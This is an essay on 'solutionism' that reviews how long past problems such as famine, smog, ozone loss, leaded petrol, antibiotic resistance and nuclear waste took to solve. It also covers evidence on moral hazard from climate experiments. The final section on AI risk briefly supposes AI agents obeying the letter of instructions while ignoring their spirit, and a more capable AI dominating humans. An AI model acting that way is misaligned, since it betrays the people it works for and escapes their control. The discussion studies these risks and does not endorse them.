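India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, and Pakistan imported 42,000 tonnes the next year. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug reported that India's harvest had risen from 12.3 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million, and Pakistan's from 4.6 million to 8.4 million. India's average yield was below one tonne per hectare in the mid-1960s and is now about 3.5 tonnes. Seed alone would not have achieved this. The Indian government guaranteed farmers a price for their grain and helped them get fertiliser, much of it made by the Haber-Bosch process. Farmers also drilled many wells.

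The forecast of famine did harm even though the famine didn't come. India's government had promoted family planning since 1952, and foreign lenders and foundations pressed it to do more. In 1976, under emergency rule, the government turned to force. Officials sterilised about 8 million people in a year, and some states refused ration cards or pay rises to men who had several children and no sterilisation certificate. An official inquiry later counted more than 1,700 deaths. China's one-child policy of 1980 owed more to other forecasts, especially the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The average number of children per Chinese woman had already halved in the 1970s, before the policy began.

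The Ehrlichs weren't solely to blame for any of this, but someone who is certain that hundreds of millions will otherwise starve can justify almost anything. The frightening forecast was wrong, and people who acted on it hurt millions. The episode therefore counts against Jonas's rule that the worse forecast should carry more weight.

The Green Revolution also has critics. The Indian activist Vandana Shiva argued in *The Violence of the Green Revolution* (1991) that it left Punjab with damaged soil, indebted farmers and social conflict. The state now pumps out about 50 percent more groundwater each year than is replenished. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argues that drought caused most of India's food shortage in the mid-1960s, so the harvest would have recovered without Borlaug.

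Stone may be right about 1967, but the longer record favours Borlaug. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in *Science* in 2003 that without improved crop varieties, food prices in 2000 would have been at least 35 per cent higher, and people in developing countries would have eaten about 13 per cent fewer calories. Borlaug claimed only to have given people "a breathing space" of perhaps thirty years, and worried about population growth nearly as much as Ehrlich did. The breathing space has lasted more than fifty years, though Punjab can't keep pumping groundwater at this rate.

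### The wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay them any rise in the total price by September 1990, adjusted for inflation, and they would pay him any fall. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, but the metals became much cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

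Many people have treated the result as proof that innovation beats scarcity. In *Luck or Skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) tested this by tracking the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007. They found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, and by a wide margin. In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski treat the wager as a short sale, as if Simon had borrowed the metals, sold them and promised to buy them back ten years later. He could therefore have won at most $1,000 but could have lost far more. They conclude that if Ehrlich had chosen his resources carefully, he should have won more often than not.

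The asset manager Jeremy Grantham pointed out that if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The economist Mark Perry answered that a broad index of commodity prices fell in real terms between 1934 and 2013. Simon was lucky in his decade, which began when prices were high and included the 1985 collapse of a cartel that had kept the price of tin up.

A win for Ehrlich wouldn't have proved much either. Metal prices rose steeply in the 2000s largely because China was building cities and factories, while hundreds of millions of Chinese people were escaping poverty. In 1995 Simon offered to bet again, on any trend in human welfare. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider instead proposed fifteen environmental and social trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide levels. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on how well people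 lived, not on the atmosphere. By then the two sides were mostly making predictions about different things, and both could have been right if people lived longer on a warmer planet.

### Smog

People in Los Angeles were complaining of stinging eyes by 1943, when a newspaper described a "daylight dimout". But Crawford dates the first warning about the health hazards of car exhaust to a 1923 medical journal article. Los Angeles smog forms when sunlight acts on unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) and nitrogen oxides from car engines. Engines also emit carbon monoxide, which is poisonous by itself.

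A catalytic converter removes carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from engine exhaust. The exhaust passes through a ceramic honeycomb coated with platinum, palladium and rhodium, metals that speed up chemical reactions without being used up. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water, while nitrogen oxides lose their oxygen and become nitrogen. Doing both is difficult because the first reactions need spare oxygen in the exhaust, but nitrogen oxides break down best when there is hardly any.

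The converters that American carmakers fitted from 1975 dealt only with the carbon compounds. From 1981 the carmakers fitted "three-way" converters, with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that continually adjusts the fuel. This keeps the mixture close to 14.7 parts of air to one of petrol by weight, where both kinds of reaction work well. Engineers had tried many alternatives first. General Motors demonstrated two steam cars in 1969, but they took minutes to warm up and got less than about ten miles to the gallon.

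Crawford reports that by the early 1980s emissions of nitrogen oxides had fallen by 76 per cent from the levels of the 1960s, and those of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 96 per cent. These are the reductions that federal law required of new cars, but the average car on the road was several years old and considerably dirtier. Before any controls, a typical American car emitted about 10.6 grams of hydrocarbons, 84 of carbon monoxide and 4.1 of nitrogen oxides per mile. The limits for new cars in 1981 were 0.41, 3.4 and 1.0 grams, which are reductions of 96, 96 and 76 per cent.

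Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer who had made his name in oil refining, demonstrated a catalytic air purifier in 1954 and said he was confident that people could get rid of the menace "if we want to". Crawford writes, "By the 1960s, we wanted to." But the carmakers didn't, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of having agreed since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required cuts in car emissions of about 90 per cent within roughly five years, although no carmaker yet knew how to achieve them. Regulators also had to make filling stations sell unleaded petrol, because lead coats and ruins the catalyst.

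Europe had no such law at the time. European companies fitted converters to the cars they sold in America in the 1970s, but most of the cars they sold at home had none until common European limits took effect in 1993. Engineers deserve the credit for making clean cars possible, and Congress had to extend its deadlines when they weren't ready, but legislators decided when people would get the cars.

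According to research Crawford cites, cleaner air has saved many thousands of lives in Los Angeles, even as more people drove there. The city still exceeds the federal ozone standard on many days each year.

### The ozone layer

The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, were introduced as a safety measure. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, which could poison a family if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who had also led the work on leaded petrol, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace them. To show how safe CFCs were, he inhaled one in front of an audience and used it to blow out a candle.

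CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Testing refrigerators could not have revealed this danger, which the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified in 1974, more than forty years after Midgley's demonstration.

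The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but further action was slow. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. By then, British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far worse than anyone had predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before scientists confirmed that CFCs had caused the hole. The treaty at first required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments made rich countries stop nearly all production by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund pays poorer countries to comply. Members agreed to give the fund another $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

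The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of solutionism on a global scale. Countries have phased out more than 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it bans. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065 if the chemicals were never controlled.

Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) repeats the 2022 international assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The hole in any one year is weak evidence about long-term recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years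 of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed this to unusual weather. It reported that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000, and that recovery was still on track for later this century.

Reimann and colleagues (2026) explain that the treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators had expected this use to decline and assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of the chemicals would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), their study found that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by six to eleven years.

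Scientists found an earlier violation, illegal CFC production in eastern China, by measuring the air. Emissions fell soon after they published the evidence. At their November 2026 meeting, however, the treaty's members failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

A future technological fix, putting aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet, could also affect the ozone layer. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, covers the effects of doing this. The full report is due at the end of the year.

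### Leaded petrol

Scientists at the US Public Health Service were worried about leaded petrol in 1922, before it went on sale. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from lead poisoning, which had made several of them violently delirious. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist who co-wrote the 1923 article on exhaust, warned that the damage would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. In 1926 a government committee found no good reason for a ban and recommended further research, most of which the lead and motor industries funded for the next forty years.

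In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. As American regulators phased out leaded petrol, partly to protect catalytic converters and partly to protect children, the amount of lead in people's blood fell. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

A 2022 study by Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. A loss of that size would hardly matter to most individuals, but across a population it pushes many more people below the level at which they can manage school or work.

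Leaded gasoline is a worse case for solutionists than a problem nobody could solve, because refiners could have used ethanol from the start. The change took a century because it depended on proof of harm, which the people selling the lead had little interest in finding. Nobody had good measurements of low doses until Patterson's, though the companies had the money to make them in the 1920s.

### Antibiotic resistance

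Fleming repeated his warning about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, and by 1948 more than half of the *Staphylococcus* infections at one London hospital were resistant to penicillin. Chemists produced methicillin, which killed those strains, and British doctors began using it around 1960. Within about a year, they found bacteria resistant to it.

Chemists discovered most of the important classes of antibiotics before 1970, and few companies are now looking for new ones. Hospitals keep a good new antibiotic in reserve for infections that nothing else will cure, so its maker sells very little. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year. The British government now pays companies a fixed annual fee for certain antibiotics, however few doses its hospitals use.

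Hospitals have had some success against resistant infections without new drugs. Bloodstream infections with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus* in England fell by about 80 per cent between 2003 and 2011, after the government set reduction targets and made hospitals report every case. Worldwide, though, a large study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistance directly caused about 1.1 million deaths in 2021.

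Nobody can solve this problem permanently, because bacteria will keep evolving. People can stay ahead of them, which is all that Deutsch or Crawford would promise, but current spending is too low to be sure of it.

### Nuclear waste

In 1957 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended burying highly radioactive waste deep underground, preferably in salt. Engineers have since studied salt, clay and granite in detail, and most specialists think deep burial would be safe.

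American politicians have found it much harder to choose a site for nuclear waste. In the early 1970s the government abandoned a plan to bury it in a Kansas salt mine. A 1982 law committed the government to start taking waste from power stations by 1998, and in 1987 Congress decided to consider only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevadans objected, and the Obama administration stopped the project after the country had spent about $15 billion. Around 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel are still at power stations and other temporary sites, and the government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect it.

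Finland did better by giving each candidate town the right to veto the repository. The council at Eurajoki agreed to host it, and parliament approved the site in 2001. Engineers began trial runs in 2024, 67 years after the American recommendation. Finland's rock was no better than that of several other countries, so the difference lay mostly in how the Finns made the decision.

Decades of delay over where to put spent nuclear fuel have cost a lot of money, but the fuel has hurt hardly anyone while stored in dry casks. A much shorter delay in removing lead from petrol would have harmed millions of children. Military nuclear waste has done far more damage than the casks. In September 1957 a tank of it exploded at a Soviet weapons plant in the Urals, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area.

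### How long the solutions took

| Case | First warning | Remedy | Delay | Harm meanwhile | What did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food shortage | 1948 (Vogt) | High-yield wheat in South Asia by 1968 | 20 years | Widespread hunger | Mostly engineering, with price guarantees |
| Smog | 1923 | Three-way converters, 1981 | 58 years | Lung damage and early deaths | Both |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | End of most CFC production in rich countries, 1996 | 22 years | More ultraviolet light until about mid-century, or later over Antarctica | Both |
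| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Last country stops selling it for cars, 2021 | 99 years | Lower intelligence in generations of children | Mostly law |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1945 | Partial: new drugs, hygiene, limits on use | 81 years so far | Over a million deaths a year | Neither has been enough |
| Nuclear waste | 1957 | Deep burial, in trials in Finland from 2024 | 69 years so far in most countries | High costs; serious accidents with military waste | Engineering, held up by politics |

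The length of each delay depends on the dates chosen. Measured from 1943 to the first catalytic converters, for example, the delay over smog was 32 years. But the delay over lead is long by any reasonable choice of dates, and the speed of the remedy had little to do with how hard the engineering was. The catalytic converter was difficult to invent, while refiners could leave out the lead without inventing anything.

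Progress on ozone was faster for reasons that don't always apply. Only a few companies made most of the CFCs, they could also sell the substitutes, and the hole looked alarming on a map. Climate change doesn't have the first two advantages to the same degree, because nearly everyone burns fossil fuels and the companies that sell them mostly don't sell the replacements.

Another objection to a list that starts from warnings is that many warnings are false. For the second volume of *Late Lessons*, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that wasn't real. The agency that published the volume favours precaution, and the count would miss a false alarm that did harm other than through regulation, as the Ehrlichs' did. The study still helps correct the belief that most scares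 turn out to be false.

### Successes are easier to count

Successes are easier to document than failures because they have a date, an inventor and usually a statistic. Historians can name the year when carmakers adopted the three-way converter, but the failure to solve antibiotic resistance has no date because the problem is still going on. An estimate of how long solutions take will therefore be too low if it counts only solved problems. The four finished cases in the table took about 50 years on average. Adding the two unfinished ones at their present ages raises the average to 58, which is still too low because neither has ended.

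The Simon-Ehrlich wager shows the same bias on a small scale. Simon would have lost in some other decades, but because nobody bet on those, people mostly retell the story of the one he won.

Solutionists can reasonably reply that people forget successes too. Crawford remarks that you could go your whole life "without ever thinking of the catalytic converter", and the same is true of most solved problems. Parents who have never seen a case of diphtheria don't think of its control as a success. Newspapers report the problems that remain. So it isn't clear whether memory makes the record look better or worse than it is.

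Crawford also argues that the record is too long and too broad for luck to explain. People have solved problems in farming, navigation, medicine, engineering and management, and he concludes, "This was not a fluke. We did not get lucky." The best evidence for this comes from overall rates, which can't be cherry-picked because they count failures as well as successes. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in twenty-five do, including those whom antibiotics failed to save.

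The totals show that people have solved problems faster than new ones have killed children, but they can't rule out luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. If the chemical industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole would have formed everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause. He concluded that people had been extremely lucky. Midgley chose chlorine without knowing that his choice would matter to the ozone layer.

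### Nobody survives to record extinction

The record also cannot include a case in which humanity destroyed itself, because nobody would be left to write it down. Historians will always find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous its past was.

Suppose there are 1,000 planets on which the chance of extinction is 1 per cent a century, and another 1,000 on which it is 50 per cent. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safer planets and one of the dangerous ones would still be inhabited. Historians on all of these planets would look back on an unbroken record of survival. A historian on the dangerous planet would be badly wrong to conclude that her world was safe, but she would find no sign of the danger in her archives.

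Philosophers disagree about what such a survivor should believe. Some argue that her survival is good evidence of safety, because nearly all surviving historians live on safer planets and so she probably does too. Others answer that this assumes there are plenty of safer planets. If there is only one world, they argue, its historians would see a clean record whether it was safe or not, so the record is very weak evidence of safety. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) named the resulting blind spot the "anthropic shadow". They argued that people will tend to underestimate the likelihood of any kind of disaster that would probably have prevented them from existing.

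A solutionist can reply by pointing to disasters that leave survivors. Wars and epidemics vary in size, so if the largest were likely, there should have been many that killed a third or half of humanity. There have been very few, and the bias affects this evidence much less because survivors would have reported such disasters. The reply doesn't work for all-or-nothing dangers, such as a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, because they have no smaller versions to count.

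Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They tested whether observer bias could have misled them, and found their estimate consistent with how long other mammal species and earlier human species had lasted.

That is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids, but it doesn't cover the dangers people create, which go back only to the first atomic test in 1945. Even if we ignore observer bias, a world with a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction would have about a 45 per cent chance of surviving its first 80 years, so 80 years of survival can't rule out a risk that high.

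## Whether belief in solutions makes people act or relax

Crawford objects to complacency and defeatism partly on psychological grounds. He expects people to do nothing if they deny a problem or think it hopeless, and to act if they accept that it is real and believe it can be solved. His critics expect belief in a solution to make people relax. They call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where someone insured against theft may stop locking the door. In debates about technology, it means that confidence in a fix weakens other efforts against the same danger.

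A householder who hears about a new flood barrier might perceive less risk, stop supporting a ban on building near the river, or cancel the expensive work of raising her house. People often treat evidence about one of these changes as evidence about the others, but she could feel safer and still want the ban, or support the ban and never spend any money. Nearly all the recent experiments are about climate change.

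### Hope and fear

In 2014 the world's carbon emissions didn't grow, for the first time in 40 years. Some commentators thought this good news would motivate people who were weary of gloomy messages. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested this in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* by giving 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help cut emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also didn't make people more confident that their efforts would work.

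*A cautionary note about messages of hope* is good evidence against cheering people up with a favourable trend, which is roughly what the New Optimists do. It is weaker evidence against solutionism, because the participants read about progress that other people had already made rather than a solution that needed their help.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes another experiment, which did include solutions. Everyone read the same facts about global warming, but half the articles ended with apocalyptic warnings and half with possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce emissions. People who read about solutions were more willing to believe in global warming and had more faith that science could solve it. So reading about solutions may help people accept that a problem exists, though we can't tell from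 this experiment whether they would then do anything about it.

Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey whose categories resemble Crawford's. People with "false hope" agreed that nature would take care of climate change, and people with "fatalistic doubt" agreed that humans couldn't affect it. Both groups were less inclined to contact officials, sign petitions or support climate policies. People with "constructive hope", who thought humanity would rise to the occasion, were more inclined to do these things.

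That fits Crawford's claim that both blind attitudes make people passive. But it is only a correlation, and someone who thinks nature controls the climate may not believe that emissions matter. The survey also found that people with "constructive doubt", such as those who thought most people were unwilling to act, tended to be more engaged. They resemble Crawford's prescriptive optimists, who work for a good outcome whatever they forecast. Confidence may therefore matter less than he sometimes suggests.

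### Sharing a message and planting a tree

The largest experiment of this kind measured effort as well as opinions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises proposed by experts, or to a control group that read a literary passage. They then measured belief in climate change, support for policies, and willingness to share a climate message on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed.

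The exercise that strengthened belief the most, which made climate change feel closer, raised it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 points. Upsetting information about climate change increased sharing the most, by 12.1 per cent. But no exercise increased tree planting, and four, including the upsetting information, appeared to reduce it.

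Fear appeared to work very well when judged by shares alone. The exercises that appeared to reduce tree planting were also the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience, and the results don't show that fear made them lazy. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other exercises increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained.

One of the eleven exercises, which described successful collective efforts such as the restoration of the ozone layer, came close to the solutionist message. It didn't increase tree planting either, even after the adjustment for time. Reading about a past success may be too weak a treatment to show much, but the result is still disappointing for anyone who hopes that the history of solved problems will inspire people to work on new ones.

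*Boosting climate motivation with psychological interventions* describes a follow-up with 3,055 people in six countries, using a different task that measured effort. An exercise that made climate change feel closer increased the work people were willing to do. The same exercise had seemed to reduce tree planting in the original study, which suggests that the length of the exercises was partly responsible for that result.

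Other researchers have tested response efficacy, the belief that an action will work. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) compared 17 exercises on 7,624 people, with response efficacy as one of three themes. The exercises that were most effective at getting people to share news articles stressed the social relevance of climate change instead.

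Solutionists can take more encouragement from a study published in January 2026. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports that Vlasceanu's team tested 17 exercises on more than 30,000 Americans to see which would lead them to join collective action, such as demonstrating or writing to a representative. The most consistently effective exercise gave evidence that people can succeed when they act together and also made the point that taking part feels good. It increased some kinds of advocacy by up to ten percentage points. Because the exercise combined both messages, the increase can't be attributed to belief in success alone.

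### Moral hazard

The best-known evidence for moral hazard comes from an online experiment with 984 American adults, which Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues reported in 2017. Participants felt less threatened by climate change if they had read about removing carbon dioxide from the air in general, about machines that capture the gas, or about burning crops for energy and burying the carbon. People who felt less threatened were also less supportive of policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests didn't have this effect.

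This is an indirect effect, and it can exist even when support for the policies doesn't fall. Suppose reading about a machine lowers people's sense of threat by 0.2 points, and each point of threat is associated with half a point of policy support. The indirect effect is a loss of 0.1 points. If the same text also adds 0.1 points by persuading readers that climate policy is practical, their overall support doesn't change. Campbell-Arvai and her colleagues found some positive direct effects that partly offset the loss. The link between threat and support was only a correlation, since they hadn't assigned anyone a level of threat.

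The same team later ran two more experiments. In one, some people read about both carbon removal and the damage from climate change, some read about only one, and some read about neither. The results were mixed, but the University of Michigan's headline gives the main conclusion: *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*. Dörpmund (2025) still described the research on carbon removal as conflicting.

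People have reacted differently to putting reflective aerosols into the stratosphere, which sounds more alarming than removing carbon. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues surveyed 2,509 Americans for *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025). Some read about the aerosols and their risks, some about the need to cut emissions, some about both and some about neither. All then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. No message had a statistically significant effect on average support, and the estimated effects were all slightly positive.

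Reading about the aerosols also made people less confident that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions. The drop was 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 44th percentile. So the experiment shows that balanced information about a fix doesn't make people relax. It can't show what happens when people come to believe in the fix, because this information made them doubt it.

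In an earlier experiment, which Antoan and colleagues discuss, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues did try to make people believe in a solution. Some Americans read that with the aerosols "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change, and their support for cutting emissions fell. A more moderate description had no such effect. This supports Crawford's distinction between solutionism and complacency, but it should also worry him, because his phrase "thermostat for the Earth" could easily sound like the more optimistic description.

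Experiments with real money have found little sign of moral hazard. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and two colleagues gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, at €1 per 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Those who had read only basic information about climate change bought 4.00 offsets on average, and those who had also read about aerosol injection bought 4.59. A third group read extra information about climate change instead, to check whether a longer text alone changed behaviour, and bought 4.22.

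The differences between these averages weren't statistically significant. The gap of 0.59 is consistent with anything from about 0.1 fewer offsets to 1.3 more, so a large fall is very unlikely. With statistical controls, reading about the aerosols increased purchases by about 0.8 offsets, which was significant. But Antoan and colleagues note that some of the controls were answers people gave after reading the text, which can bias the estimate. Merk and her colleagues also excluded nearly half of the people who finished, mostly for going too fast. Their experiment is good evidence against strong moral hazard among careful readers, but rather weak evidence that reading about the aerosols motivated anyone.

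In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner observed how about 340,000 Facebook users responded to advertisements for an American environmental group. In the first of three experiments, mentioning solar geoengineering made no consistent difference to how many people "liked" the group. But in the second, 2.06 per cent of liberals who saw an advertisement about cutting emissions signed up for the group's newsletter, compared with 0.89 to 1.32 per cent of those who saw advertisements that mentioned geoengineering or carbon removal.

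The wording of the advertisements casts doubt on moral hazard as the explanation. The lowest rate, 0.89 per cent, came from an advertisement that urged people not to let solar geoengineering distract them, which gave readers no obvious reason to relax. They may have found an unfamiliar technology confusing or off-putting, or wanted to hear about something else.

### Engineers and officials

Crawford addresses his case for solutionism largely to the people who develop technology. Experiments on the public are weak evidence of how developers would respond, because an engineer knows more about a fix than a survey participant who has just read two paragraphs about it, and the engineer's career may depend on it.

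The closest study, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz's *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?* (2018), asked 253 climate researchers to divide an imaginary global budget between cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, removing carbon and reflecting sunlight. Experts on carbon removal or on reflecting sunlight didn't set aside less for cutting emissions than other climate researchers did. More than nine in ten of all respondents thought the risks of using aerosols to reflect sunlight were large.

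The result is reassuring about these researchers, but only 4 per cent of them had a background in engineering. About half worked in Germany, where a major research programme was set up to assess such technologies, not to develop them. Because this was a survey, not an experiment, the people who entered the field may already have been unusually cautious. The budget they divided was also imaginary, so their choices had no real consequences for them.

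Officials are harder to study than the public, and their decisions may matter more. In an online geoengineering group's discussion of the paper by Antoan and colleagues, the political scientist Olaf Corry objected that elites would probably decide whether to use the aerosols. He pointed out that most Americans already want faster action on climate change and haven't got it. Even if no voters changed their minds, a fix could weaken other efforts by giving fossil-fuel companies an argument or by making their investments look safer.

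Corry is right that opinion experiments can't rule this out. McLaren and Markusson trace a history of promised climate technologies that is consistent with his worry, but as SRM360's *Facts and Myths* explains, nobody can compare what happened with a world in which the technology was never on offer. Experimental games can partly substitute for that comparison. Merk and Wagner cite one in which players contributed more to preventing a shared loss when they could also use a risky geoengineering technology. However, the players were not ministers and faced no pressure from a coal industry.

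### Seat belts, levees and smoking

These results don't carry over directly to other technologies. Climate change is unusual in that one person's efforts hardly affect it and many people already have settled political views about it. The aerosols are also an unusual fix because the idea frightens people, which may be why it hasn't made them relax. A more attractive fix could do so.

Seat belts are a better test of whether an attractive fix makes people relax. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, cancelling the benefit. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths among people in cars, with no clear sign of more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Crawford's comparison between geoengineering and seat belts is therefore consistent with the evidence about seat belts.

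Levees are a worse case for him. After Congress approved new hurricane defences for New Orleans in 1965, developers built tens of thousands of homes on low-lying land that the levees were supposed to protect. Hurricane Katrina flooded many of them in 2005. Landowners and local governments had gained a great deal by treating the marsh as safe, whereas a driver gains very little by driving worse in a seat belt. Moral hazard seems most likely where relaxing is profitable, and cutting emissions more slowly is profitable for many companies.

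The best evidence for solutionism's combination of fear and hope comes from public health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of experiments on 248 groups, totalling more than 27,000 people. Messages meant to frighten people changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and worked better when they described an action that would reduce the danger. Crawford recommends a similar approach, but a citizen can't remove most of her own danger from a pandemic or climate change the way a smoker can by quitting.

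### Testing solutionism itself

Most of these experiments change what people expect to happen. Solutionism also requires people to accept the full danger and work on it, so a fair test would compare it with both of its rivals. Researchers could describe the same danger, such as a leaking chemical store, to four groups. The first would read that the leak was minor and under control, the second that it was serious and nothing could be done, and the third that it was serious but that specified work might stop it. The fourth, a control group, would read only the basic facts. If Crawford is right, the third group should do the most of the four.

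Researchers would need to measure how much work people do, not only how willing they are to do it. They could offer a tedious but useful task, as Vlasceanu's team did, and measure again some months later. They should also include a version in which someone else is already supplying the solution, since critics would most expect people to relax then. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, they would need about 1,570 people in each.

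Recruiting that many engineers would be difficult, but a smaller trial could look for larger effects. Researchers could hide several faults in a design for a chemical plant and ask engineers to review it. One group would first learn that an automatic shutdown system was meant to catch anything they missed, a second would also see the system's record of failures, and a third would hear nothing about the system. The researchers would count the faults each group found and the hours it spent looking. If the first group found fewer faults than the third, that would be moral hazard among the people Crawford most wants to reach.

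## Artificial intelligence as a current test

By the autumn of 2026, the people who build the most capable AI systems were arguing in public about whether they could make those systems safe in time. Unlike with wheat and smog, nobody yet knows the outcome, so solutionists have to commit to a forecast.

Crawford expects people to solve the problem of AI risk. Writers who treat AI as a normal technology expect to contain the risk by familiar methods. Followers of Deutsch say the danger most people describe does not exist. Advocates of a halt to AI development think solutions will come too late without one.

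### Crawford's lenses and levels

In The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks*, Crawford compares AI with four things people already know something about:

- As software, AI will have bugs. Testing will find some of them, and others will turn up only when people use the system for real work.
- As a complex system, it may look stable and then collapse with little warning, as financial systems do.
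- As an agent working for someone else, it may obey the letter of an instruction and ignore the spirit, like an employee who chases a bonus at the firm's expense.
- As a more advanced culture or species, it may dominate people as European empires dominated other societies, or as humans dominate other animals.

He added that he didn't yet have solutions for any of these. Whether people can solve the problem in time depends heavily on which comparison is right. Companies survive most software bugs and dishonest employees and learn from them, but people might not get a second attempt with a more capable species.

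In an interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Crawford expected AI to fail in the ways that complex systems and badly supervised agents do, and thought some disaster on the scale of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown was likely. But he called the species analogy much more speculative and warned against drawing firm conclusions from thought experiments. The warning is fair, but it also counts against confidence that AI will remain a tool, because that confidence rests on much the same kind of reasoning.

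The interviewer asked whether AI was moving too fast for trial and error. Crawford replied that people had begun studying its dangers extremely early, and that he knew of few technologies studied this way for so long before they could do much. He also cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that a field needs either data or a rigorous theory to make progress. AI safety had neither for decades, but researchers now have capable systems to experiment on, and Crawford suggested that the field may be entering a golden age.

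These two answers don't fit together very well. If researchers could learn little until capable systems existed, their decades of worry gave them only a small head start. They would have to learn most of what they need between the arrival of systems worth studying and the arrival of systems too powerful to correct, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

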